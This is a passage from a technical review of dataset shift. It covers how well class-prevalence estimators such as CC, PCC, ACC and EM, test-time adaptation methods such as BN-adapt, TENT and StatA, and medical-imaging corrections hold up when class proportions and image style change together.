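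A theoretical reason to expect this is that, under covariate shift, averaging the correct source class probabilities over the target gives the correct prevalence. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, makes this argument and gives two reasons it can fail in practice. The probabilities may be badly calibrated, or the target may consist largely of inputs that were rare in the source, so the classifier had few examples to learn from. A classifier trained only on electronics reviews has the second problem with nearly every book review.

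Tasche also shows that one simple way of estimating target prevalence is wrong. It takes the source probabilities that flagged and unflagged cases are positive, and weights them by the shares of target cases that the classifier flags and leaves unflagged. Even if p(y|x) is the same in source and target, flagged cases in the target may be more likely to be positive, on average, than flagged cases in the source. In Tasche's example, a single measurement separates the classes imperfectly, 30% of the source is positive, and the target contains many more high measurements. The true target prevalence is about 76%, but the method gives about 63% when the classifier flags every case that is more likely positive than not.

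The review experiment, however, is weaker support for PCC than it looks. In the rows where prevalence stays at 50%, an estimator that ignored the target and always returned the training prevalence would have made no error. PCC tends to stay near the training prevalence, so its success in those rows may owe as much to this tendency as to reliable probabilities. Both products in this experiment always have the same share of positive reviews. A sharper test would use products with different shares, say 80% for books and 40% for electronics, and change only the mix. Prevalence would then change while p(y|x) stayed fixed, and PCC would have to track the change.

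### When both change

González and colleagues conclude that EM and similar methods do best when products and prevalence change together. This is true for moderate changes in the product mix. In the experiments with 50% positive training reviews, EM had the lowest or joint-lowest error whenever prevalence changed and the share of books differed by no more than 30 percentage points between training and test.

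The conclusion does not hold for a complete switch of products. When the switch is from electronics to books and 25% of the test reviews are positive, the unadjusted count is off by 2.9 points and EM by 13.3. From books to electronics, at the same prevalence, EM has the lower error, 12.4 points against 19.4 for the unadjusted count. The team ran 12 combinations of a complete switch and a change in prevalence, including some with 25% or 75% positive training reviews. EM had the lowest error in five of them, the unadjusted count in two, and ACC, PACC or DyS in the other five.

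The classifier's error rates explain most of this pattern. The published errors don't show whether an estimate was too high or too low. But if we assume that the unadjusted count overestimates low prevalences and underestimates high ones, a single pair of error rates for each row of the next table closely reproduces the count's errors.

| | Positive reviews flagged as positive | Negative reviews flagged as positive |
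|---|---|---|
| Same mix | 86% | 15% |
| Electronics to books | 65% | 14% |
| Books to electronics | 80% | 32% |

A classifier trained on electronics reviews misses many positive book reviews, but its false positive rate does not rise. One trained on book reviews labels about a third of negative electronics reviews as positive.

When a quarter of the test reviews are positive, the unadjusted count is almost 8 points too high even with the same mix of products, because the many negative reviews produce false alarms. Moving from electronics to books loses about a fifth of the positive reviews, which lowers the count by about 5 points and almost cancels the excess. Moving from books to electronics adds false alarms and increases the excess to 19 points. At a prevalence of 75%, the unadjusted count is already too low with the same mix of products. The missed book reviews make it much worse, while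 the false alarms on electronics change it little.

ACC subtracts the excess predicted by the source rates, which would otherwise have offset the missed reviews. With the rates from the table, the two-class error formula gives ACC errors of 8, 16 and 23 points from electronics to books, at prevalences of 25%, 50% and 75%. The reported errors are 6.9, 14.7 and 22.5. The unadjusted count is therefore accurate at 25% only because two errors happen to cancel. Someone who chose it based on that result would be off by 23 points when three quarters of the reviews were positive.

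The rates do not explain why EM often did worse than ACC, since both depend on the same assumption. One likely reason is how EM treats reviews the classifier is undecided about. Suppose half of the test reviews are positive, and the classifier recognises all the negative reviews and half of the positive ones with certainty but gives the remaining positive reviews a 0.5 probability of being positive. The average probability is then 37.5%, which is 12.5 points too low. EM replaces each 0.5 with its current estimate in every round, so the estimate falls from 37.5% to 34.4% and eventually to 33.3%, the proportion of positives among the reviews the classifier is sure about.

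The same tendency helps when the uncertain reviews belong to the more common class. If a quarter of the reviews are positive and the classifier gives a third of the negative ones a 50% probability of being positive, the average probability is again 37.5%. This is now 12.5 points too high, and EM lowers it to 33.3%. The explanation fits the results in both directions. EM was the worst of the six methods from electronics to books, where positive reviews became hard to recognise, and the best from books to electronics at a prevalence of 25%. The team did not examine individual probabilities, so the explanation remains untested.

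### A subgroup that nobody labelled

A class often consists of several groups, and one of them may grow while the others stay the same. González and colleagues give the example of marine biologists who count plankton in broad classes. When a class becomes more common, it is often because a single species within it has multiplied.

They imitated this with the reviews. In training, half of the reviews are positive. Two thirds of the positive reviews concern books, and two thirds of the negative ones concern electronics. In the test samples, only the number of positive book reviews changes. This moves the prevalence of positive reviews between 25% and 75% and leaves the mix of negative reviews unchanged. At 25%, every positive review is about electronics, while at 75%, roughly 89% of them are about books.

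The corrected estimators did worse than in a comparison with the same prevalences but an unchanged mix of products within each class. CC and PCC did better, particularly at the extremes. At low prevalence, CC and PCC normally overestimate, but here the remaining positive reviews are about electronics, and the classifier misses more of these, which brings the count down towards the truth. At high prevalence they normally underestimate, but here many of the positive reviews are about books, which the classifier recognises easily, and this pushes the count up. The product itself is probably a clue for the classifier, since two thirds of the book reviews in training were positive.

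The team concludes that the correction "can become detrimental" when the class-conditional distributions change, and that there is no general way to identify reliably which type of shift has occurred. The better result for CC and PCC depends on which subgroup grows, so it is not a reason to prefer them. If the positive electronics reviews had increased instead, the classifier would have missed more of them when the count was already too low.

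A practitioner who knows the subgroups can do better by labelling them separately. If the training data had separate labels for positive and negative reviews of books and of electronics, the change would be ordinary label shift among four classes, and adding the estimates for the two positive classes would give the prevalence of positive reviews. The plankton biologists could likewise estimate the proportion of each species and add them up. This method requires enough labelled examples of every subgroup, which Office-Home lacked for its 65 classes, and it works only for subgroups that somebody has thought to label.

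### A different meaning of "positive"

In the last experiment, the reviews stay the same but the definition of the class changes. The team drew equal numbers of reviews with one, two, three, four and five stars, then trained the classifier with one threshold for "positive" and tested it with another. For example, someone might train on data in which two or more stars count as positive and then want to know the share of five-star reviews.

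An estimator uses only the unlabelled reviews, so it returns the same estimate under either definition. With the training threshold above, 80% of the reviews are positive but only 20% have five stars, so an estimate that matches the first share exactly is 60 points away from the second. As expected, the errors of all six methods grew with the distance between the thresholds. No correction based on unlabelled data can remove this error, so the user needs some labels made under the new definition.

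This kind of change can be hard to tell from the others. Moving the threshold by one star alters which reviews belong to each class, and therefore p(x|y), so a small enough change in definition would also satisfy the condition for relaxed label shift. The different labelling procedures used for the three chest X-ray collections may well have had this effect too.

A change in the definition of a positive review can also make a poor estimator look good. In one variant, the team fixed the training prevalence at 50% and the test prevalence at 75%. When the star threshold for a positive review was the same in training and test, PCC underestimated the share of positive reviews by about 15 points, while EM's error was very small. The team then counted three-star reviews as positive in training and negative in the test. The classifier still labelled them positive, which raised the count and offset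 part of PCC's underestimate. The team warns against crediting the estimator for such an improvement.

### The LeQua 2024 competition

*An Overview of LeQua 2024*, by Esuli, Moreo and colleagues, describes a public competition in estimating class proportions. In one of its four tasks, both the class proportions and the mix of products changed between training and test. The training set had 5,000 Amazon reviews, 90% about books and 10% about electronics. The organisers drew 5,000 test samples of 250 reviews each, choosing the share of positive reviews and the share of books at random for each sample.

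The organisers ranked entries by relative error, which divides the error for each class by that class's true share and averages the results over the classes. Rare classes dominate this measure. If 2% of the reviews are positive and the estimate is 4%, the absolute error for the positive class is only 2 percentage points, but the relative error is 100%. The table includes the organisers' own baselines and leaves out one team that did not describe its method.

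| Method | Relative error | Absolute error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Lamarr (team) | 0.109 | 2.2 |
| EM | 0.115 | 2.0 |
| Histogram matching | 0.116 | 2.3 |
| KDEy (matching smoothed curves) | 0.118 | 2.4 |
| UniOviedo (team) | 0.130 | 2.1 |
| ACC | 0.262 | 3.1 |
| PACC | 0.289 | 3.1 |
| CC | 1.120 | 8.3 |
| PCC | 1.456 | 10.7 |

Only three teams entered this task. The winner, Lamarr, used a method that maximises a likelihood, as EM does, but adds a penalty that draws the estimate towards equal class proportions. EM itself had the lowest absolute error. PCC, the theoretically recommended method for covariate shift, came last among the methods in the table.

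The change of products seems to have added almost no error. In a companion task on Amazon reviews, where only the prevalence changed, EM's absolute error was 2.1 points and PCC's was 10.2, nearly the same as here. The organisers suspect this is because of how they represented the reviews. They supplied 256 numbers per review from ELECTRA-Small, a language model that they say captures sentiment more than topic, instead of word counts. The class-conditional distributions may therefore have differed a great deal in the original text but very little in these features.

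The design of the task may also explain the result. If every product mix was equally likely, the share of books in a test sample differed from the 90% in training by 41 points on average. At a difference of 40 points, González and colleagues found EM errors of only 2.0 to 2.5 points with plain word counts and balanced training data, compared with 1.5 when the product mix did not change. Errors were large only when the products switched almost completely. The LeQua training set also contained about 500 electronics reviews, so no test sample consisted entirely of a product missing from the training data. Even a small share of labelled examples from the new domain may therefore keep an estimator's errors low, though neither experiment isolates that effect.

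Participants had another advantage over practitioners, because the organisers gave them 1,000 development samples with the same kinds of shift, each labelled with its true prevalence. Lamarr tuned its method on these samples. UniOviedo trained a neural network directly on whole samples and their prevalences, without classifying individual reviews. It ranked fifth, but its relative error was not significantly different from the winner's. A hospital could use this approach only if it had many past batches of patients with known prevalence, from sites that differ in the same ways as the new one.

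The organisers call two-class estimation almost a "solved problem", based on the task in which only the prevalence changed. EM's 20-point error on book reviews shows how much that judgement depends on the type of shift.

### How researchers test newer estimators

Most estimators published since then have been tested only under label shift. *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that covariate shift and changes of definition have received much less attention than changes in class proportions, and two recent methods reflect this focus on class proportions.

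*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* introduces LEIP, which first counts the classes among the most confident predictions. It then goes through the remaining examples from most to least confident, reweights each prediction by the proportions counted so far and adds its label to the count. The tests used MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs with class proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. On CIFAR-10 under the most severe shift, with 2,500 held-out images and a calibration that corrects for class bias, the mean squared error of the estimated ratios p_t(y)/p_s(y) was 0.0021 for LEIP, 0.0032 for EM and 0.0047 for RLLS. Without calibration, RLLS was the best of the three.

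In those tests, reweighting with the better estimates of class proportions raised accuracy slightly under the most severe shift, but average recall across classes fell markedly. Under milder shifts, accuracy did not change significantly.

The paper leaves relaxed label shift to future work. It would be a demanding test for LEIP, which relies on almost all of the most confident predictions being correct. If a change in appearance makes one class harder to recognise, that class will be underrepresented among the confident predictions, and LEIP will start from the wrong proportions and use them to label everything else.

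Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, modify EM by adding imaginary examples to each class in every round, which steadies the estimates for rare classes. The method learns how many to add along with the class proportions. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which are harder than CIFAR-10 and MNIST, they report estimates up to 40% closer to the true proportions than those of earlier methods. These tests, too, changed only the class proportions.

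Work on other shifts has begun. *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift* (2026) applies the family of methods that includes DyS to networks, for cases such as an opinion survey whose labelled members come from a different region of the population than the unlabelled ones. The main workshop series on estimating class proportions also has a broader successor in 2026, QCDS, which covers both quantification and classification under dataset shift.

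In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the two halves of relaxed label shift separately under unusually tight control, although they measured accuracy rather than estimates of class proportions. They trained generative models on photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals, then used them to produce artificial images whose exact class probabilities they could calculate. When they changed the class proportions from equal shares to as much as 70%, 20% and 10%, accuracy stayed between 97.4% and 97.7%. When they instead added noise to the images, producing a comparable statistical distance from the original data, accuracy fell to about 77%. The first result is almost automatic, because if a classifier gets about 97% of every class right, changing the proportions can barely affect its overall accuracy. For the same reason, simply counting its predictions would give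 nearly correct proportions under label shift. The experiment is good evidence that changes in appearance can reduce accuracy more than equally large changes in proportions, but it never combines the two, and its three classes are so easy to separate that an estimator would have little to correct.

Estimating prevalence, calibrating a classifier on the target data and calculating its accuracy there are linked problems. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, proved that a perfect method for any one of them could be used to solve the other two. For example, applying a perfect prevalence estimator only to the reviews that a classifier has flagged gives the share of flags that are correct, and applying it to the unflagged reviews gives the share of those that the classifier has missed. Anyone who claims to estimate prevalence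 without assumptions about the shift is therefore also claiming to be able to calculate a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled data.

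## Adapting image classifiers at test time when style and class proportions both change

The review estimators process a whole sample before producing an estimate. An image classifier in use often has to label pictures as they arrive, in batches of perhaps 64. Test-time methods such as BN-adapt and TENT update the model on the same batch it is labelling, so the model depends on which classes are in that batch. In RLSbench, both methods did well under severe shift once Garg and colleagues had corrected them for class proportions, but the correction involves resampling, which needs a store of target images that a newly deployed classifier doesn't have.

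### How recentring moves the boundary the wrong way

Take again the signal centred on +1 for patients with pneumonia and on −1 for everyone else. If a share q of the patients in a batch are ill, BN-adapt's recentring has the same effect as moving the boundary between the two diagnoses from 0 to 2q − 1. But the boundary that makes the fewest errors is at

−½·ln[q / (1 − q)],

which has the opposite sign whenever q differs from one half. The scanner stays the same throughout the table.

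| Ill patients in batch | Boundary after recentring | Best boundary | Accuracy, unadapted | Accuracy, recentred | Accuracy, best boundary | Flagged after recentring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% | 50% |
| 70% | +0.4 | −0.42 | 84% | 78% | 86% | 53% |
| 90% | +0.8 | −1.10 | 84% | 62% | 93% | 52% |
| 100% | +1 | Flag everyone | 84% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

When most patients have pneumonia, a doctor should need less evidence to diagnose it, but recentring makes the classifier require more. Accuracy falls on the common class and rises on the rare one.

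*Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024) measured the same failure in a real network. On CIFAR-10 batches of 500 images from a single class, updating the averages cut accuracy from 95.0% to 19.9%, although the images had not changed. With the strongest corruption, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 17.0%. Most of the damage came from the later layers, where each class has its own region of the feature space and the average depends heavily on which classes are present.

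Their remedy, Hybrid-TTN, updates only some of the averages. Before deployment, it uses labelled training images to measure how far each signal's average moves when a batch contains only one class. In use, it keeps the source averages for the most sensitive signals, keeping more of them in later layers. On the single-class batches, this reduced the loss on clean images to 8.0 points and produced a gain of 3.8 points under the strongest corruption, where there had been a loss. Across all the team's combinations of corruption and class mix on CIFAR-10, Hybrid-TTN had the best median rank, followed by the unadapted model, which ranked above BN-adapt, TENT and two other methods.

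Far less extreme batches can also make adaptation worse than doing nothing. Jang and Chung (2024), in *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation*, tested BN-adapt on corrupted CIFAR-10 images where the most common class was 100 times as frequent as the rarest and made up about 40% of the images. BN-adapt scored below the unadapted model.

Lopsided predictions are an unreliable warning sign. Jang and Chung gave one class a growing share of each batch and compared the model's average prediction with equal proportions. The gap grew until the dominant class was about 20 times as common as each of the others, but beyond 50 times it shrank, even as accuracy kept falling. The last column of the table has the same rise and fall, and a batch with only ill patients produces the same share of flags as a balanced one. An unadjusted count of a recentred model's predictions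 can therefore miss the largest shifts.

The two researchers found that the model's confidence kept falling as the imbalance grew, so their method, DART, uses both the average prediction and the average confidence. DART trains on labelled batches with many different class mixes and learns how to transform the model's scores for each. It raised BN-adapt's accuracy by 5.7 points when the most common class was 10 times as frequent as the rarest, and by 18.1 points when it was 100 times as frequent.

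### Class mix and class order

BN-adapt fails in the same way whether 90% of all patients are ill or the ill patients are just concentrated in some batches. Suppose the batches alternate between 90% and 10% ill. Half of all patients have pneumonia, as in the source, yet BN-adapt gets only 62% right. Averaging the signal over many batches would restore its accuracy to 84%. Averaging doesn't help if prevalence has permanently risen to 90%, because every batch then has the same skewed average.

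Only the lasting rise changes p(y) over the whole target, but researchers use "label shift" for both situations. *STAG* (2024), for example, applies the term "class-prior shift" to a stream that passes through phases, each dominated by a few classes.

*UniTTA* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark that controls the mix of images and their order separately. Classes can be balanced or unbalanced, and they can arrive shuffled, in runs or in long blocks. The same six options apply to the domains, such as types of corruption, which gives 36 combinations. The team generates a stream by setting the probability that the next image has the same class as the last one. For example, with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.82 for two classes, the stream settles at a 90:10 mix, with average runs of 50 and about 6 images. Shuffling would keep the mix but shorten the average runs to 10 and about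 1.

Their own method computes the averages within each predicted class and then gives every class equal weight. In the pneumonia example, if the predicted classes were correct, this would put the overall average at 0 for any mix of the two groups. A brighter scanner would still raise the average, so the method could correct for the scanner without reacting to changes in prevalence.

A method that exploits test images arriving grouped by class can reduce accuracy when the classes are shuffled. LAME keeps the network unchanged and adjusts its predictions so that similar images in a batch tend to get the same label. Vianna and colleagues found that it did well on single-class batches and poorly on balanced ones.

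### Why growing more certain can lead to collapse

Recentring moves predictions away from the common class, but TENT's other step, entropy minimisation, can move them towards it. In a batch of mostly cat images, raising the score for "cat" on every image makes most predictions more certain, and the next batch starts from a model that already favours cats. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) describes models that end up assigning every image to the same class.

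Collapse can happen even without wrong averages. *Generalized Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Continuous Dynamic Scenarios* (2023) describes an experiment on blurred CIFAR-100 images in which the network kept its source averages and entropy minimisation changed only the scales and offsets. Accuracy declined steadily as the class mix kept changing, but remained stable when the model instead learned from random batches drawn from a memory bank that kept the classes balanced. Replacing the normalisation layers therefore solves only part of the problem. *DELTA* (2023) reports that the updates favour some classes even in a balanced stream, and that unbalanced or ordered data can make this bias worse.

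### The Label Shift Adapter

In *Label Shift Adapter for Test-Time Adaptation under Covariate and Label Shifts*, Park, Yang and colleagues present an adapter for models whose training data are also unbalanced. Such a model tends to predict the classes that were common in training, and entropy minimisation reinforces this tendency. The adapter is a small network that changes the model's last layer to suit the target's class proportions.

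1. Before deployment, freeze the source model and train the adapter on labelled source images. It learns suitable changes for three class mixes: the training mix, equal classes and the training mix in reverse.
2. In use, start by assuming that the target classes are equally common.
3. After each batch of 64 images, set the new estimate of the proportions to 0.1 times the batch's average prediction plus 0.9 times the old estimate.
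4. Reduce the estimate to one number between −1 and 1 that measures how far it leans towards the classes that were common in training. The adapter turns this number into changes to the final features and the classifier's weights.
5. Apply TENT's update to the predictions of the changed model.

The estimate in step 3 is an average of predicted probabilities that gives older batches less and less weight. It does not correct for the classifier's error rates or for changes in them. Step 4 also discards most of the information about which classes are common. If a class of medium frequency in training made up most of the target data, the number from step 4 would be near 0, as it would be if all classes were equally common.

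The team trained a network on a version of CIFAR-10 whose most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest, using a loss that compensates for the imbalance. They tested it on 15 types of corruption at the highest severity, with seven class mixes. In the most unbalanced mixes, the most common class had 50 times as many test images as the rarest, with classes ranked by frequency either in the same order as in training or in reverse. The table gives accuracies in percent. IABN is a normalisation layer that takes each image's own statistics into account, so it depends less on the batch.

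| | Training order | Equal classes | Reverse order | Average of all seven mixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 56.78 | 44.74 | 33.88 | 45.08 |
| BN-adapt | 78.60 | 53.19 | 25.18 | 52.65 |
| TENT | 80.36 | 43.65 | 20.32 | 49.18 |
| TENT with adapter | 80.39 | 53.91 | 30.32 | 55.24 |
| IABN | 76.23 | 62.22 | 49.69 | 62.77 |
| IABN with adapter | 80.58 | 63.34 | 71.64 | 72.58 |

Every method in the table beats the source model on average, but some fall below it in the reverse order. TENT beats the source model by almost 24 points in the training order and trails it by almost 14 in the reverse order. Adding the adapter recovers 10 of those points, which still leaves TENT below the source model. Only the networks with IABN layers beat the source model in every mix, so the adapter was safe only with better normalisation. The team put the IABN layers in before training, so a practitioner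 can't simply add them to a finished model.

The reversal did less harm on harder datasets. With 100 classes, TENT roughly matched the source model in the reverse order (11.25% against 11.12%), and on ImageNet, with milder corruption, it beat the source model by almost 11 points. One likely reason is that no class can dominate a batch when there are so many classes. If class sizes decline in equal ratios, the most common class at this level of imbalance makes up about 36% of the images with 10 classes but only 4% with 100.

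Giving the adapter the true proportions instead of its own estimate raised the CIFAR-10 average from 72.58% to 73.91%. Most of the gain came from the balanced test set, where accuracy rose by 6 points. The crude estimate was therefore good enough in these tests, where every unbalanced mix followed the training order or its reverse.

Park and colleagues also tried ordinary reweighting with estimated proportions, together with entropy minimisation, on the network with IABN layers. In the reverse order this scored 39.72%, 10 points below IABN alone. If a model still predicts the classes that were common in training too often, its estimates of their proportions will be too high, and reweighting will reinforce the mistake, as it did for the hospital with the much noisier scanner. Entropy minimisation may also have contributed to the drop. On CIFAR-100 the same combination raised accuracy in the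 reverse order from 19.16% to 23.38%.

### Changes in style

The team then used three datasets in which image style changes between source and target. VisDA-C and Office-Home follow the RS-UT protocol, which makes the classes that are common in the source rare in the target, and vice versa. DomainNet keeps its own class proportions.

| | VisDA-C | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 51.45 | 49.39 | 64.26 |
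| BN-adapt | 49.33 | 48.88 | 67.32 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 49.50 | 50.01 | 68.96 |
| LAME | 50.72 | 47.46 | 62.20 |
| TENT | 48.68 | 51.15 | 70.34 |
| TENT with adapter | 72.97 | 52.78 | 71.63 |

On VisDA-C, all seven existing test-time methods in the main comparison scored below the source model, by at most 3 points. The adapter raised TENT's accuracy by 24 points. *DELTA*, tested separately, reached 50.10%, and a method designed for unbalanced adaptation without source data reached 61.02%.

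The test favours the adapter because it uses the reversed source mix, one of the three mixes the adapter trains on before deployment. On DomainNet, where class proportions differ naturally and less severely, the adapter improved TENT by only 1.3 points. Randomly drawn target proportions, as in RLSbench, would better test whether one number can describe the mix.

Another probable cause of the small Office-Home gains is that the clip-art target fills only 16 batches. Each batch updates only a tenth of the estimate, so the initial assumption of equal classes accounts for about half of the estimate, averaged over the stream. The adapter changed TENT's accuracy on the two clip-art tasks by −1.15 and +0.10 points, but raised it by more than 3 points on three of the other four. Similarly, on DomainNet, accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points on each task with the largest target, ordinary photographs, but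 fell on some tasks with smaller targets. If the predictions can wait, someone with a few hundred images would do better to collect them all before estimating the proportions.

### Vision-language models

CLIP classifies an image by comparing its features with those of a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". Researchers compare its predictions after adaptation with its unadapted, or zero-shot, predictions. The most widely tested versions use a transformer that normalises each image separately, so the class mix of a batch doesn't affect the averages used for normalisation. But the class mix can still cause errors in adaptation methods that group or store images.

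Zanella, Fuchs and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, tested CLIP on eleven datasets, including satellite images, textures and car models. In one test they varied the number of classes in a batch, which changes the mix. In another they presented the classes in sequence, which changes only the order. The table gives average accuracy in percent, and a dash marks a combination they did not report.

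| | 1–4 classes, batch of 64 | 25–50 classes, batch of 1,000 | All images at once | Stream, one class after another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 65.2 | 65.2 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| Dirichlet | 68.5 | 45.3 | 29.5 | – |
| ZLaP | 27.5 | 52.2 | 66.4 | – |
| TransCLIP | 38.9 | 62.0 | 70.3 | – |
| TENT | – | – | – | 64.5 |
| TDA | – | – | – | 66.6 |
| StatA | 70.4 | 69.8 | 69.9 | 69.1 |

TransCLIP was the best method when every class was present, but it fell 26 points below zero-shot CLIP when a batch held only a few classes. It groups similar images into clusters that tend to be equal in size, so it spreads the images of two or three classes over many labels. Dirichlet penalises the number of classes it uses and has the opposite weakness of merging many classes into too few labels. TENT's small average drop in accuracy in the stream comes mostly from the satellite images, where accuracy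 fell from 48.3% to 37.0%.

StatA, the team's own method, stayed above zero-shot CLIP in all four columns. It represents each class by a centre in the feature space, which starts at the features of the class's text. If n images in the batch appear to belong to the class, the new centre is

[n / (n + 1)] × (average of those images) + [1 / (n + 1)] × (text features).

A class with no images keeps its original centre, so it does not drift towards images of other classes. A class with nine images moves nine tenths of the way towards them. Adapting to each image separately is an even simpler safeguard. MTA, which combines altered copies of a single image, scored 66.6% in every test because no other image can affect its predictions.

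StatA's advantage also depends on the network. *Von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model with Dynamic Shrinkage for Realistic Test-Time Transduction* (2026) reports results for CLIP with a ResNet-50, an older kind of network. With this network, StatA averaged 58.4% in a weakly ordered stream, just below the zero-shot 58.7%, and lost 5.4 points on flowers.

*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TTABC, the largest recent comparison, which tests more than 20 methods under changes in style, image corruptions and class order. On heavily corrupted ImageNet pictures, zero-shot CLIP was right 25.51% of the time, TENT 26.94% and DeYO, a more selective form of entropy minimisation, 34.98%. BCA, which uses its own predictions to update both its model of each class and its estimate of class frequencies, dropped to 3.93%. The classes in this test are equally common,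 so a method that estimates class proportions can fail badly even when those proportions have not changed.

To test the effect of class order, the team kept the images and the overall class mix the same but made each class arrive in fewer, longer runs, which they call label shift. Most methods stayed close to zero-shot CLIP and got worse as the runs grew longer. StatA and MOON improved, reaching 53.51% and 71.02% respectively when each class arrived in a single block. Both classify the images in a batch jointly, so they can exploit the tendency of neighbouring images to share a class. That is useful for video, but these scores are weak evidence of how the methods would perform on a shuffled stream in which one class has become permanently more common.

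The same benchmark also illustrates how much the normalisation layers matter. BATCLIP, which adjusts them continuously, left the transformer's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures almost unchanged (66.92% against 66.72%). On the ResNet-50 version, which has batch normalisation, accuracy fell from 58.15% to 36.36%. The two networks differ in other ways too, but the result is a reason to check which kind of normalisation a CLIP model has before adapting it during use.

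*Domain Recentering and Confidence-Weighted Prior Calibration for Vision-Language Models* (2026) corrects for changes in both style and class proportions. It fits a Gaussian mixture to the features of unlabelled target images and uses it to recentre each image's features. It then adjusts CLIP's scores using estimated class proportions, giving confident predictions more weight in the estimate. The method estimates the mixture and the proportions once, from a separate set of target images, so the order of later images cannot affect the predictions. However, the estimated proportions become outdated if the class mix changes again.

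## Medical images: a new hospital or scanner together with a new disease rate

A hospital that adopts a classifier trained elsewhere usually differs from the training site in both its equipment and its patients. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) gave these changes names that are now common. Prevalence shift is a change in how common the disease is, which on its own is label shift. Acquisition shift is a change in how the images are made, for example because of a different scanner, resolution or protocol. Manifestation shift is a change in how the disease looks in the body, perhaps because patients arrive at a later stage. Acquisition and manifestation shift both alter p(x|y).

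These changes tend to arrive together because moving a model to a new site can cause several of them. Castro and colleagues describe a team that develops a brain-tumour model on high-resolution research scans of mostly older patients, then deploys it in clinics with weaker scanners and younger patients. The images are worse, and the younger patients have a different mix of tumour types. Admission and referral rules add to the problem because they determine who gets scanned. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 82 studies and still lists as unresolved what a model can reliably carry over when protocols, labelling practices and disease rates all change at once.

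The size of the scanner effect depends on the type of image. In *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on images from one manufacturer's scanners and tested them on another's. They measured the AUC, the chance that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it (guessing gives 0.5). On average, the AUC fell by 0.097 for MRI, 0.067 for X-rays and 0.02 for CT. In the worst case, a prostate MRI model's AUC fell from 0.791 to 0.505. The AUC does not depend on the disease rate, so a change in that rate alone cannot explain these losses.

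### When only the disease rate changes

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, studied changes in class proportions alone. They took 30 medical classification tasks and changed the proportions by leaving out images, so each class kept its appearance. When prevalence changes, the predicted probabilities lose their calibration, the decision threshold is no longer the best one, and scores from the development data no longer reflect performance at the new site.

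Their remedy needs an estimate of the new prevalence but no new labels. It recalibrates the trained classifier for that prevalence and adjusts the decision rule to match. Across the tasks, this gave better decisions and more reliable performance estimates than current practice.

The threshold adjustment follows from Bayes' rule. If missing a case is c times as costly as a false alarm, a hospital with prevalence q should flag a patient when

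f / (1 − f) > (1/c) · [p_s / (1 − p_s)] · [(1 − q) / q],

where f is the classifier's original probability of disease and p_s is the source prevalence. With equal costs and a source prevalence of 50%, the threshold on f is 0.5 when prevalence stays the same and 0.9 when it drops to 10%. If a missed case is nine times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold at 10% prevalence goes back to 0.5. A screening programme may therefore have good reason to keep an old threshold even though prevalence has fallen.

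The rule assumes label shift and a good estimate of q. If the scanner has changed too, it is safer to estimate q from an outside source, such as a disease registry or a population survey, than from the classifier's outputs.

### Aligning predictions after a scanner change

Other corrections assume that the disease rate stays the same when the scanner changes. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) propose one called unsupervised prediction alignment (UPA), which adjusts the classifier's scores.

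1. Collect the scores of reference patients from the old scanner and of unlabelled patients from the new one.
2. Replace each new score with the reference score at the same rank. A score higher than 90% of the new ones becomes the score that was higher than 90% of the old ones.
3. Apply the same conversion to later patients from the new scanner and keep the old decision threshold.

The team trained a breast-cancer model and set its threshold on 3,221 screening cases from one scanner, so that it was equally accurate on images with and without cancer. They then tested it on three scanners from other manufacturers, using 1,000 unlabelled cases from each scanner for the alignment. The table gives Youden's index, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which is also the divisor in the two-class confusion-matrix estimator.

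| New scanner | Images with cancer | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (IMS Giotto, Hungary) | 1.8% | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| C (Siemens, UK) | 1.9% | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| D (GE Healthcare, UK) | 1.8% | 0.644 | 0.640 |

On scanner B, alignment more than doubled the index. On scanners C and D, alignment barely changed the index, but it largely restored the balance between kinds of error, because the old threshold had produced too many of one kind. About 250 unlabelled cases were enough for good results.

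UPA makes the classifier flag the same share of patients on the new scanner as on the old one, whatever the true disease rate. This was nearly right in these tests, where 2.5% of the reference images and 1.8% to 1.9% of the others showed cancer. In a second test, on tissue images from different hospitals, half the images at every site were positive. Roschewitz and colleagues state that the method assumes roughly constant prevalence, which they consider reasonable for screening programmes with similar populations.

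The effect of an error in this assumption depends on how common the disease is. For example, a classifier used with an unchanged scanner might be right about 82% of patients both with and without the disease, with scores that follow a bell curve in each group. If prevalence doubles from 2.5% to 5%, alignment lowers the share of cases the classifier finds by less than 2 percentage points, because almost all the scores still come from healthy patients. If prevalence rises from 38% to 61%, that share drops from 82% to about 65%, because alignment removes the increase in high scores as if the scanner had caused it.

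The single-signal pneumonia example shows how the two kinds of correction interact. Prevalence falls from 50% to 10%, and the brighter scanner adds 1 to every patient's signal. The table gives accuracy.

| Correction | Same scanner | Brighter scanner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 55% |
| Threshold adjusted to the true prevalence | 93% | 86% |
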